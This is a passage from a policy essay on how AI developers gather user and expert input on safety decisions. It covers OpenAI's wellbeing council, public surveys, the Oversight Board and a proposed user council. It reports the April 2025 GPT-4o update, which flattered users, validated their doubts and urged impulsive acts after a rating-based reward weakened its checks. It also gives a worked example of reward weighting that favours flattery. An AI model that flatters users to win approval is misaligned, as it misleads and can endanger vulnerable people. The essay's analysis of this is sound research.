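OpenAI introduced its expert council on 14 October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says members advise the company, ask it questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) listed eight members at launch, but OpenAI's announcement now lists six. Most are researchers in psychology, child development or the use of technology in mental health care, and one is a former paediatrician who ran a health foundation. ICT&health adds that the council had no suicide prevention specialist, although the Raine family was already suing OpenAI.

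OpenAI chose the members itself, and it does not describe any of them as representing users or as having been through a mental health crisis. Some may have been through one, but judging by the descriptions, that is not why the company appointed them. By contrast, consumer organisations designed the selection process for the American federal subcommittee of mental health consumers.

Council members can learn about plans that users never see. They meet the teams they advise and discuss how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. But in its announcement, OpenAI does not promise to reply to their advice, and it says it remains responsible for its decisions.

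The experts have influenced some of those decisions. Several of them advised OpenAI on which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their advice made the messages more caring and respectful to both teenagers and parents, but does not mention consulting any teenagers. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced another feature developed with expert help, which lets adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify when the user may need support. A user whose relatives once had them committed to hospital might want to know exactly what would trigger the message and whether they could cancel it. Clinicians might ask the same questions, but the answers would not affect them personally.

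OpenAI also consults a broader pool of doctors, the Global Physician Network. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* says the network will work alongside the council. In October 2025 the company reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped with ChatGPT's conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, including by writing ideal answers and rating the chatbot's responses. By their ratings, an updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject.

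Clinical training is useful for this work, and the clinicians influenced a model's behaviour more directly than most patients' councils influenced a ward. But they also defined what counted as an undesirable answer, and they agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of ratings. People who had relied on GPT-4o in a crisis might have preferred some of the answers that the clinicians marked down. Those preferences might have been mistaken, but OpenAI's figures do not show whether they were, because only clinicians rated the answers.

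The dispute over erotica shows how OpenAI treated the council's advice when it conflicted with the company's plans. Sam Altman announced the feature on X hours after OpenAI had introduced the council, and without warning his staff. OpenAI briefed the council on its plans in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The members unanimously objected that erotica could make people unhealthily dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get round the age checks. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned against creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the members that it meant to proceed.

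Their concern about minors was well founded. OpenAI's age-estimation system had at times misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With around 100 million under-age users a week, about 12 million of them would have been misclassified at that rate.

OpenAI postponed the launch in early March and put it on hold indefinitely later that month, as The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports. The company said it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment. The council had raised similar concerns, so its advice may have contributed to the decision. But some employees had also questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors thought the commercial gain too small to justify the risk to its reputation. Employees can refuse to build a product and investors can withhold money, while the council's members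 can do little more than resign. The case shows that OpenAI was prepared to overrule a unanimous council, but not that it ever released a product against the council's unanimous advice.

### Surveys and forums on how models should behave

Anthropic ran an early experiment in public input in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. Anthropic trained its models on a "constitution", a written list of principles. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted a given principle better. Those choices supplied the reward for further training. People who write the principles can therefore influence the model's behaviour without rating its answers.

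About 1,000 American adults voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, kept statements that had support across different groups of voters, and rewrote them as principles. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with different needs.

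In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The two performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias across nine social characteristics, including age and disability. This is better evidence of an effect than most studies of patient involvement offer, because the researchers could directly compare two otherwise similar models, while a hospital cannot run the same ward both with and without patient involvement.

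But the public's model was a research model, and Anthropic never promised to sell one like it. In March 2024 the company said that Claude 3's constitution included one principle from the public's version, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic chose that principle, and the participants had no way to object to the omission of the others.

Meta's community forums gave people more time to think. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss Meta's questions about chatbots. They read briefing materials, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and took the same survey before and after. Majorities in each country accepted that chatbots could remember past conversations and behave like humans, as long as people knew about it. Meta gave its AI assistant a memory in January 2025,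 but its competitors were adding the same feature, so Meta would probably have done this whatever the forum concluded.

OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English. Each person saw between five and twenty invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask them to comment on the Model Spec itself. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the larger disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

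The 80 per cent figure does not mean that people approved of four-fifths of OpenAI's rules. The company chose the requests, and it acknowledges that the model doing the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences. The model may therefore have ranked popular answers higher even where the Model Spec left the matter open.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether it would bring the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals by hand. The researcher caught some points that the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a chatbot to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent. Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and changes already under way. OpenAI did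 not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, describes one change OpenAI adopted and two it did not. The adopted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because it risked large-scale political targeting. A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

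OpenAI had good reason to wait because, as it pointed out, participants had considered erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. Yet Altman announced the feature seven weeks later. OpenAI could cite the survey to support either waiting or going ahead, much as NHS managers could cite a user group's views when it suited them.

Public input had the least chance of changing the rules that matter most for safety. OpenAI warned that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places at the top the rules that users cannot override, which mostly prohibit behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe, physical harm or lawbreaking. Lower down are defaults, such as tone, which users can change by asking, so participants had most influence over behaviour that users can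 often adjust themselves.

Surveys of this size can also miss small groups who may be at greatest risk. If OpenAI drew 1,000 weekly users at random, it would have about a 50 per cent chance of including none of the 0.07 per cent who, by its own estimate, show possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50). Even if the sample included one, that person's answers would barely affect the overall results. A random sample can show what most users want, but people who have had delusions involving a chatbot need another way to be heard.

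In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset based on the same survey. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) records participants' reasons for preferring one answer to another. Participants ranked answers, rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, and could write their own criteria. After removing unusable material, the researchers had around 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. On a request for legal ways to avoid hiring women, for example, participants wanted the model to warn about the penalties for discrimination.

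The full dataset preserves a lot of disagreement. When the researchers use it to score an answer, they multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by sixteen people counts only twice as much as one rated equally highly by one person. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views in the sample, so an unusual need is more likely to be left out.

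They also tested whether the scores could predict which new answers people would prefer. Given two answers, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons. Both results were somewhat promising for research, but OpenAI did not commit to making its models score higher. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score is not always better, since participants' criteria may conflict with safety or intellectual freedom.

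### How ratings and complaints reach a developer

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Far more people can do this than could join a survey, and their ratings can directly affect how a model behaves. Developers often use such judgements to train a separate reward model to predict how much people will like an answer, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher predicted scores. OpenAI may combine several such signals, and it decides how much each one counts.

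Suppose that a user asks for an opinion on a plan to put their savings into a weak business. The developer scores each possible answer by combining its main measure of quality, m, with the rating that users are likely to give, u:

score = (1 − w) × m + w × u

The weight w is the share of the score that comes from user ratings. Suppose a candid answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for likely rating, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9.

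| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 | Candour |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | Flattery |

The result changes when the weight passes 37.5 per cent, even if every user's ratings stay the same. Users supply u, but the company chooses w. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down cannot see the weight, vote on it or ask the company to leave their rating out of the calculation.

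Something like this happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model's flattery in check. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

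Some expert testers had told OpenAI before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update on 25 April. Three days later, after people had complained publicly about the flattery, the company began to reverse the update, and it admitted that releasing it had been the wrong call.

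The episode is awkward for both sides. Anyone who thinks developers should simply do what users like must explain why ratings helped produce a worse and possibly dangerous model. But users also quickly identified the problem once they could discuss it openly. Their explanations of what was wrong gave the company different information from their ratings of individual pleasing answers.

Ratings also record how people feel in the moment. A man developing a delusion may give a thumbs-up to every answer that encourages it. Six months later he might be able to tell the developer which answers made him worse, but the rating buttons don't let him report this. Psychiatric services learned to value former patients partly for this kind of hindsight.

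OpenAI promised several changes after the incident, including treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if tests with users looked good. It also planned an optional testing phase in which interested users could give direct feedback before some launches. These testers could raise problems early enough for OpenAI to act on them, but the company would still decide whom to admit and what to do with their comments.

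Users can also complain or send comments through a form. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes in the Model Spec, though anyone at OpenAI can propose a change and only its staff can approve one. Because OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a user who dislikes an answer can check whether the model made a mistake or followed the company's policy. The user can then object to the mistake or the policy, but cannot make OpenAI answer the objection.

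### Appeals to Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has given an outside body, the Oversight Board, power to overrule it on individual posts. The board began taking cases in 2020, and its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped Meta select the other members. A user who has exhausted the company's own appeals can ask the board to review a decision to remove a post or leave it up.

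Hardly any of these users get a hearing, because the board chooses its own cases and users cannot require it to take theirs. By the end of 2021 it had received more than a million appeals and issued 20 decisions, or about one for every 50,000 appeals. Fourteen of those decisions overturned Meta's original decision. The board tries to choose cases that raise wider issues, so its rulings may also help people who never appealed.

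Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decisions about posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta doesn't have to adopt but must respond to publicly, normally within 60 days. Neither of OpenAI's expert bodies has a comparable right to a public response.

In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful content. In April the board criticised the company for announcing these changes hastily and without saying what it had done to assess their effect on human rights. Although the board could make Meta take down a particular post, it could not restore the old policy.

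In 2024 Meta's Oversight Board considered explicit AI-generated images of two female public figures, one in India and one in the United States, and found that Meta should have removed the Indian post sooner. The decision protected a woman who had not made the image and may never have used the tool that made it, so an appeals body can help affected non-users as well as users.

A similar board would be harder to use for appeals about a chatbot's behaviour. Meta can easily restore one person's post without changing any others. But OpenAI would have to keep running GPT-4o if one user won an appeal against its retirement, and a family's successful appeal against a rule on suicide would change the rule for everybody. An appeals board might work better for closed accounts, or for decisions to refuse a particular professional access to information.

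The board is more independent than any of the other channels. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund it in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot amend the board's charter without the agreement of the board and the trustees. These arrangements come close to meeting Arnstein's test for partnership, and they show that a technology company can limit its own power. But they protect the board's members, whom users do not elect, and Meta could eventually decline to give the trust more money.

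### Where the channels stand on Arnstein's ladder

The same channel can rank differently on Arnstein's ladder for different people. Arnstein would call the role of the experts on OpenAI's council placation if they were the citizens concerned, but users have no place on the council.

| Channel | Who takes part, and who picks them | Decision it touches | Must the company reply? | Users' rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
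| OpenAI's council and physicians | Experts whom OpenAI picks | Safeguards and answers to distressed users | No | None |
| Published Model Spec | Anyone can read it | Model behaviour | No | 3. Informing |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Members of the public, recruited for Anthropic | Principles for a research model | No | 4. Consultation |
| Collective alignment | Members of the public whom OpenAI recruited | Wording of the Model Spec | No | 4. Consultation |
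| Meta's forums | Members of the public, recruited for Meta | General principles for chatbots | No | 4. Consultation |
| Ratings and complaints | Users who choose to send them | Training, launches and the Model Spec | No | 4. Consultation, at most |
| Oversight Board, single posts | Users appeal; the board picks cases | Whether a post stays up | It must obey | 4. Consultation |
| Oversight Board, policy advice | Board members | Meta's content rules | Yes, publicly | 4. Consultation |

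Ratings barely belong on Arnstein's ladder. She counted surveys as consultation, but people usually know when they are answering a survey. Many people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down may think they are only commenting on one answer and not realize they are helping to train the next model.

The Oversight Board has much more power than the users who appeal to it. It has something like delegated power over individual posts, because its decisions prevail over Meta's. A user who appeals can submit a statement but has no vote on the decision or on who joins the board. An English patients' council that could only raise complaints with managers had less power than the board, but patients spoke for themselves there.

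### Why developers turn to experts

Developers have several reasons to prefer expert advice. Experts may know about dangers that users cannot see, such as how a permissive rule could enable large-scale manipulation. OpenAI gave this as a reason for seeking more expert input before making major changes based on its survey. A child psychologist has seen many distressed teenagers, while most teenagers know only about themselves and their friends. A company can more easily share confidential plans with eight people under contract than with a large group of users, some of whom may be suing it.

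The expert testers were right about the GPT-4o update and the users who tried it were not, which seems to strengthen this case. But OpenAI had asked the testers to look for faults, while the users were mostly just using the product. The participants in OpenAI's survey similarly judged short invented conversations one at a time, without briefing papers on the risks. A council of experts might also have given poor advice if its members had only clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

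Meta's forum is a fairer guide to what ordinary people can do, because participants had information and time to discuss it. Its questions were fairly general, so it does not show that they would give good advice on a dangerous model. The forum also suggests that a company can correct some of the faults it finds in public input by changing how it asks for that input.

OpenAI also does not treat expert advice as decisive. It released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, and when a council unanimously objected to its plans for erotica, it said it would proceed. In both cases the company made the decision itself, giving weight to the evidence it found most persuasive. That is a defensible way to run a company, but it means lack of expertise cannot be the only reason users have no place in these decisions.

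Users know some things that experts can learn only from them, as staff did on the British crisis ward where patients helped to improve admissions. Chatbot users, for example, may know how it feels when a familiar model suddenly changes its manner while they are in crisis. Although a psychiatrist can judge whether the model's new answer is clinically sound, only the user knows whether they closed the chat after reading it and told nobody else.

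Researchers who build AI for mental health have rarely drawn on users' knowledge. *Ethics and Law in Research on Algorithmic and Data-Driven Technology in Mental Health Care* (Gooding and Kariotis, 2021) reviewed 132 papers and found that only four (3 per cent) had substantively involved people who used mental health services, although user involvement in the field had been official policy in several countries for decades. The papers predate ChatGPT, and practice may have improved since. But few studies have given users a proper chance to advise, so developers have little research to support a claim that experts give better safety advice than users.

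## How a user council could work and which decisions it could cover

A user council would be a standing body of AI users with defined rights in a developer's safety decisions. Its value would depend largely on which decisions it covered. Someone who talked to a chatbot through a night of suicidal thoughts can tell the developer things no clinician saw, but probably has nothing to add about whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

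### What users know that developers do not

Wu argues that benchmarks and internal tests often miss what users do with a model and how a change affects them. For instance, a developer's records of a conversation about suicide may show that the chatbot gave a hotline number, but not whether the person called it.

Much the same is true of dependence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) treats attachment to the chatbot as a concern when it comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI sees the person's conversations with the chatbot, but not whether they have stopped ringing their friends. People who have come through this may remember when the chatbot began to crowd out everything else and what made them stop.

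Teenagers know how their classmates get round age checks, and adults whom the system mistakes for children know what they lost and how hard it was to prove their age. When a company withdraws a model, the people who used it know which of their routines the replacement breaks. Wu points out that a new model can be better on average but worse for some people. In 28 per cent of the #keep4o posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users argued that nothing equivalent existed.

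People do not need technical training to contribute. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, researchers used comic strips to discuss a proposed AI tool with 16 peer workers and 10 service users at a peer-run organisation in New Jersey. Participants could judge a scene from a support session much more easily than a description of a language model. They warned that generic advice might not fit local circumstances, and that the tool could damage trust between peer workers and the people they helped.

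Tests of dangerous capabilities, however, cover subjects that people learn nothing about from years of ordinary chatbot use. A cyber test measures whether a model can break into a computer network, and a biological test measures whether it gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Harm from these capabilities would also fall mostly on affected non-users, meaning people an AI system can harm even though they don't use it. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients would suffer whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT.

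*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers community governance of AI, instead separates technical choices, such as the number of layers in a model, from choices about a model's behaviour and values. It considers the first group badly suited to communities and says the second could benefit from wide input. This division is sensible, but it is awkward for limits on dangerous requests, which would fall in the second group because how much risk to accept is a question of values. Users know something about how such limits obstruct legitimate work. A nurse may have been refused an answer about overdoses, and a security engineer may have been unable to get help testing her own network. A council could collect such cases without deciding how much help a model may give with an attack.

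| Decision | What users can add | Who bears most of the risk | Suitable role for a council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to people in crisis | How an answer felt and what they did next | Users and their families | Advice before a change; delay or referral |
| Limits on emotional dependence | When their use became harmful and what helped | Users and their families | Advice before a change; delay or referral |
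| Age checks | How people evade them and what mistakes cost | Children, and adults mistaken for children | Advice before a change; delay or referral |
| Withdrawal of a model | What the replacement cannot do for them | Existing users | Advice before a change; delay or referral |
| Refusals on cyber and biological questions | Which legitimate work the refusals block | Mostly affected non-users | Reports of wrongful refusals |
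| Cyber and biological capability tests | Very little | Mostly affected non-users | Sight of the published results |
| Emergency rollback | Early reports of the fault | Depends on the fault | Review afterwards |

### Whether the people affected should have a say

One reason to include people in a decision is what they know. Another is the affected-interests principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from India, where the state must generally get the consent of 80 per cent of affected families before it acquires land for a private company's public-purpose project. Officials can apply this rule because land has boundaries and they can list the affected families, but nobody could list everyone whom a model with strong hacking skills might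 harm.

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided, so nobody can settle who should take part on that basis until the decision has been made. Including everyone who might be affected would give almost everyone a say in almost everything. To limit this, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stake in the decision.

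On that version, the principle favours users in some decisions and the wider public in others. Withdrawing a model matters a great deal to the people who rely on it and hardly at all to anyone else. Releasing a model that can attack hospitals gives its users a slightly better assistant but exposes everyone to the risk. If users had extra votes on that release, the people who gained from the model would decide how much danger others face. Elected governments and their regulators have a better claim to speak for the public on such releases, although they may do it badly.

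A rival principle would give a say only to the people who must obey a rule, even if it affects others. This suits psychiatry well, because a detained patient must obey the ward's rules and a neighbour need not. It also favours chatbot users, since the developer's rules govern their conversations. But it would leave out people with a great deal at stake. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of child welfare software, which is used by caseworkers but affects foster children and foster families.

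The most defensible arrangement is therefore a council that gives users most but not all of the seats and deals only with decisions where users have the largest stake. Even those decisions can affect other people. A chatbot that encourages a man's delusion about his neighbour endangers the neighbour as well. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI projects, cites the view that the public interest results from balancing interests fairly through recognised procedures. A council could contribute to such a procedure, but its majority vote would not by itself establish what is in the public interest.

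### Random panels, reserved seats and user organisations

Random selection seems the fairest way to fill a council, because neither the developer nor the activists can choose the members. But a random panel, like OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people, can easily miss the people whose safety is most at stake. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week.

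A random panel of 200 would still have about a 74 per cent chance of including none of these users (0.9985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). The table gives the same calculation for two other groups and other panel sizes.

| Group | Share of users | Panel of 20 | Panel of 200 | Panel of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% | 99% | 87% | 25% |
| Chose GPT-4o on a given day, January 2026 | 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
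| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week | 0.15% | 97% | 74% | 5% |

A panel would need about 2,000 members to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one person from the last group, and that person would have one vote in 2,000.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem. OpenAI's estimate covers a single week, and many more people must have had such a conversation at some point. If their share were ten times as high, a panel of 200 would include three of them on average and would have only a 5 per cent chance of including none. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change. But three people in 200 could still lose every vote on how a chatbot should answer someone in their position, and a council small enough to meet regularly would probably have none.

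Reserved seats solve this problem by guaranteeing places to people with particular experience, but somebody has to decide who qualifies. OpenAI could use its distress-detection systems to find candidates, but few people would welcome an invitation prompted by their suicidal conversations, and the company would be choosing its own critics. Open applications would avoid both difficulties, though they would favour people who are comfortable talking about what happened to them.

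User organisations can nominate people they know and support them afterwards. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or visual impairments. Under a contract that paid for its time, each organisation assembled 400 photographs for training and testing AI and wrote licence terms for their use. The organisations used what they remembered about how others had misused images of their members, which a random sample of disabled people might not have known. But one project lead in each organisation made the final decisions about its photographs, so the quality of representation depended heavily on that person. The organisations also worried that they could not check whether anyone obeyed their licences.

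Existing groups of chatbot users are small, and some barely accept that the others' complaints are legitimate. A council that relied entirely on them would mostly hear from people who loved a model or suffered because of one. It seems best to combine reserved seats for the people at greatest risk, members nominated by organisations, and a few members drawn by lot, who could tell the rest when a proposal would annoy other users.

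Some users are too ill, too young or too busy to sit on a council. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints independently, can act for them. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied software that a Dutch city uses to assess welfare claims. They held mapping workshops with two people each from the municipal ombudsman, civil society organisations and the city's staff. The participants helped to identify dangers that were not apparent from the city's public register of algorithms, such as wrongly denied benefits that claimants could not effectively contest.

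The ombudsman's staff added the least to the researchers' map of the system. One explained that their work was about "the human interest", while the map showed the system's side. An ombudsman for chatbot users would probably also be good at finding out what happened to one person but less suited to judging a general rule. It would therefore complement a council rather than replace it. The ombudsman could investigate single cases and pass on any patterns, and the council could press the developer to change the rule behind them.

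### An illustrative council

The design below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the parts would fit together. A law or a settlement with a regulator would have to set the rules, because a council that the developer could dissolve would have no standing.

The council has 20 members, and 13 of them are users. Five of these users have been through a crisis, a delusion or a period of dependence that involved a chatbot. Four rely on the product for work or because of a disability, and four are chosen at random. Relatives, including bereaved parents, have three separate seats so that they are not counted as users. Affected non-users hold the other four. At least two of the users are under 21, because the council deals with age checks. Clinicians and engineers attend when members ask them to, but do not vote.

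| Feature | Illustrative rule | Psychiatric model |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Thirteen of 20 for users | American planning councils, with a user majority added |
| Selection | User organisations nominate; an independent panel appoints; four members drawn by lot | The federal subcommittee whose selection process consumer organisations designed |
| Funding | $5 million a year, which the developer must pay into an independent trust | Dutch client councils, whose costs the institution must pay |
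| Information | Incident and complaint data every three months; test results before a planned change | The 1986 American advocates' access to records |
| Reply | Written reasons within 30 days, with a copy to the regulator | Dutch duty to give reasons; planning councils' comments, which go to the federal government |
| Delay | Up to 60 days, once for each planned change | Dutch right of consent, in a weaker form |
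| Referral | A three-person panel makes a binding ruling | Dutch disputes committee |

The budget could pay each member $40,000 a year for part-time work, employ 15 staff at an average cost of $200,000 and leave $1.2 million for research and travel. The total is less than half a cent a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The trust would receive the money even if the council had just embarrassed the company, and members would not have to apply for funding every year, as English patients' groups had to.

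Access to data may matter more than the voting rules. The Dutch city's register recorded that officials had assessed privacy and fundamental rights, but not the results. De Troya and colleagues obtained the rights assessment and found that nobody tracked the software's error rate. When asked about errors, the city had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The researchers also thought the city might be handling complaints one by one, in which case nobody would notice that the same fault had affected many claimants.

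A developer's council would therefore need aggregate figures as well as individual stories, and some say in what the company measures. In medicine, researchers often measure what is quick to collect instead of what patients care about. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 18 per cent of diabetes trials used an outcome important to patients, such as pain or loss of vision, as their main measure. A chatbot developer can easily count how often its model offers a hotline number. Users might ask the developer to find out, with people's consent, how many were glad of the model's answer a month later.

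The power to delay is weaker than the Dutch veto, but it gives the council something to bargain with. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a different way to stop a harmful AI agent. People receive credits, which they can spend to support the agent if it benefits them or to halt it if it harms them. The scheme combines the credits by quadratic funding, which in its usual form takes the square root of each person's contribution, adds the roots together and squares the total. Many people spending a few credits each therefore count for more than one person spending the same total.

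It could also leave a small group of victims with little chance of stopping a harmful chatbot. Suppose a million people gain slightly from a chatbot's manner and spend one credit each, while it seriously harms a thousand others. The supporters' total is 1,000,000², or a trillion. If the side with the larger total won, each victim would have to spend more than a million credits to halt the chatbot. Under simple addition, just over a thousand credits each would be enough. A council with reserved seats protects small groups better, because their influence does not depend on their size.

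### How the council would handle a planned withdrawal

On 24 November 2026, Blake reported that OpenAI had confirmed a retirement date for GPT-5.6 and was already rolling out its replacement, GPT-6.2. Suppose the illustrative council had existed and OpenAI had to notify it 90 days before any planned withdrawal.

On the first day, OpenAI sends the council its reasons for the change, the number of people using GPT-5.6 on each kind of account, and a comparison of how GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 answer people in crisis. The council asks user organisations what their members would lose. Suppose it learns that most people will hardly notice the change, but that several thousand disabled users have daily routines that depend on GPT-5.6 and do not work with GPT-6.2.

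By day 30 the council advises OpenAI to go ahead, but to keep GPT-5.6 available to those users for another six months and preserve its weights. Neither request would be unusual. *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reports that companies almost never delete a retired model completely, and that some models disappear from the app but keep running behind the scenes.

OpenAI has until day 60 to reply. Suppose it agrees to preserve the weights but refuses the extra six months because of the cost. The council can accept this, or 11 of its members can vote to postpone the withdrawal by up to 60 days while the two sides negotiate. If they still disagree, either side can refer the matter to the three-person panel. OpenAI can also ask the panel to lift the delay immediately if keeping the model available would be dangerous.

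This procedure would make the company say why it was withdrawing a model. OpenAI cited low use and improvements in newer models as its reasons for retiring GPT-4o. By contrast, OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, attributes the retirement to concern about users' dependence and mentions eight lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises. A short delay would have caused OpenAI some expense and inconvenience if the reason was low use, but it could have led to deaths if the reason was danger.

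The panel could have roughly estimated that danger. On the highest estimate, about 900,000 people still used GPT-4o. If they showed signs of suicidal planning as often as other users, about 1,350 of them would have shown such signs in a given week, and a 60-day delay would have covered more than eight such weeks. Clinicians had also judged GPT-4o's answers in such conversations worse than those of an updated GPT-5. The panel would probably have allowed a delay only if OpenAI kept switching these conversations to a safer model, as it was already doing. Many of GPT-4o's supporters would have disliked that condition, but they would have seen the evidence for it and could have disputed it.

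### Scale and speed

Twenty people cannot know what 1.2 billion users want. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger version of this argument. It reviews attempts to involve outsiders in shaping foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products depend, and finds that most only consulted people or included them in limited discussions. It calls this limit a "participatory ceiling" and gives two causes. The first is that a few companies control the models and have little incentive to share power. The second is that the models are meant for every purpose, while people contribute best to decisions about a setting they know. For example, a teacher may have plenty to say about an AI tutor in her own classroom but no useful opinion on whether an AI should value respect above clarity.

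Suresh and colleagues propose that people participate through a middle layer between the general model and each product, where those from one field, such as health care or journalism, set shared standards and check models against them. For example, patients' organisations could pool recordings of different accents to give every clinic a reliable transcription tool, something no clinic could do alone.

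A user council would avoid part of the problem by dealing with particular situations, such as a conversation about suicide, instead of a model's values in general. It could also set up smaller groups for particular fields and ask peer-run mental health services or disability organisations to lead them. The council would still be limited when a fault came from the underlying model's original training, because it could ask the developer to fix the fault but would have little idea how.

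AI agents might help a council collect the opinions of many thousands of users. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which an AI agent interviews each user, then takes part in discussions when the user is absent. Users can inspect and correct the results. The instructions for similar agents in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) forbid them to invent views for the people they represent, or to accept or reject proposals on their behalf. This limit is sensible because if agents could vote, software, possibly the developer's own, would replace users on the council.

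Developers could object more strongly to the time a council takes. OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o and about four months after releasing them. Ninety days' notice would have been about a seventh of GPT-4o's 641 days in ChatGPT but about three-quarters of GPT-5.1's time there.

The council could deal with this by negotiating a general policy on withdrawals, covering notice, preservation and help for people who need longer, and then examining only the exceptions. In an emergency the developer would act first and explain afterwards, as it would have had to do with the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. A company might call every awkward decision an emergency, so the panel would need the power to reverse a decision if there turned out to be no emergency.

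The council would not slow the race to release more capable models, because it would have no power over capability tests. It could delay a launch only over matters such as how a new model answers people in crisis. A developer might still lose customers through such a delay if its competitors had no council, which is a good reason for a law to cover all developers.

### Secrecy, capture and cover

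Developers have legitimate secrets, including unreleased products and the details of their safeguards. But they already share some plans with outside experts, so confidentiality doesn't rule out a council. Members could sign agreements that protect these secrets but leave them free to publish their advice. Anyone suing the company would have to stay out of discussions about their own case. Incident reports also contain other people's private conversations, and being a user doesn't give a council member the right to read them. The council's staff could prepare summaries and ask the person concerned before showing members anything more.

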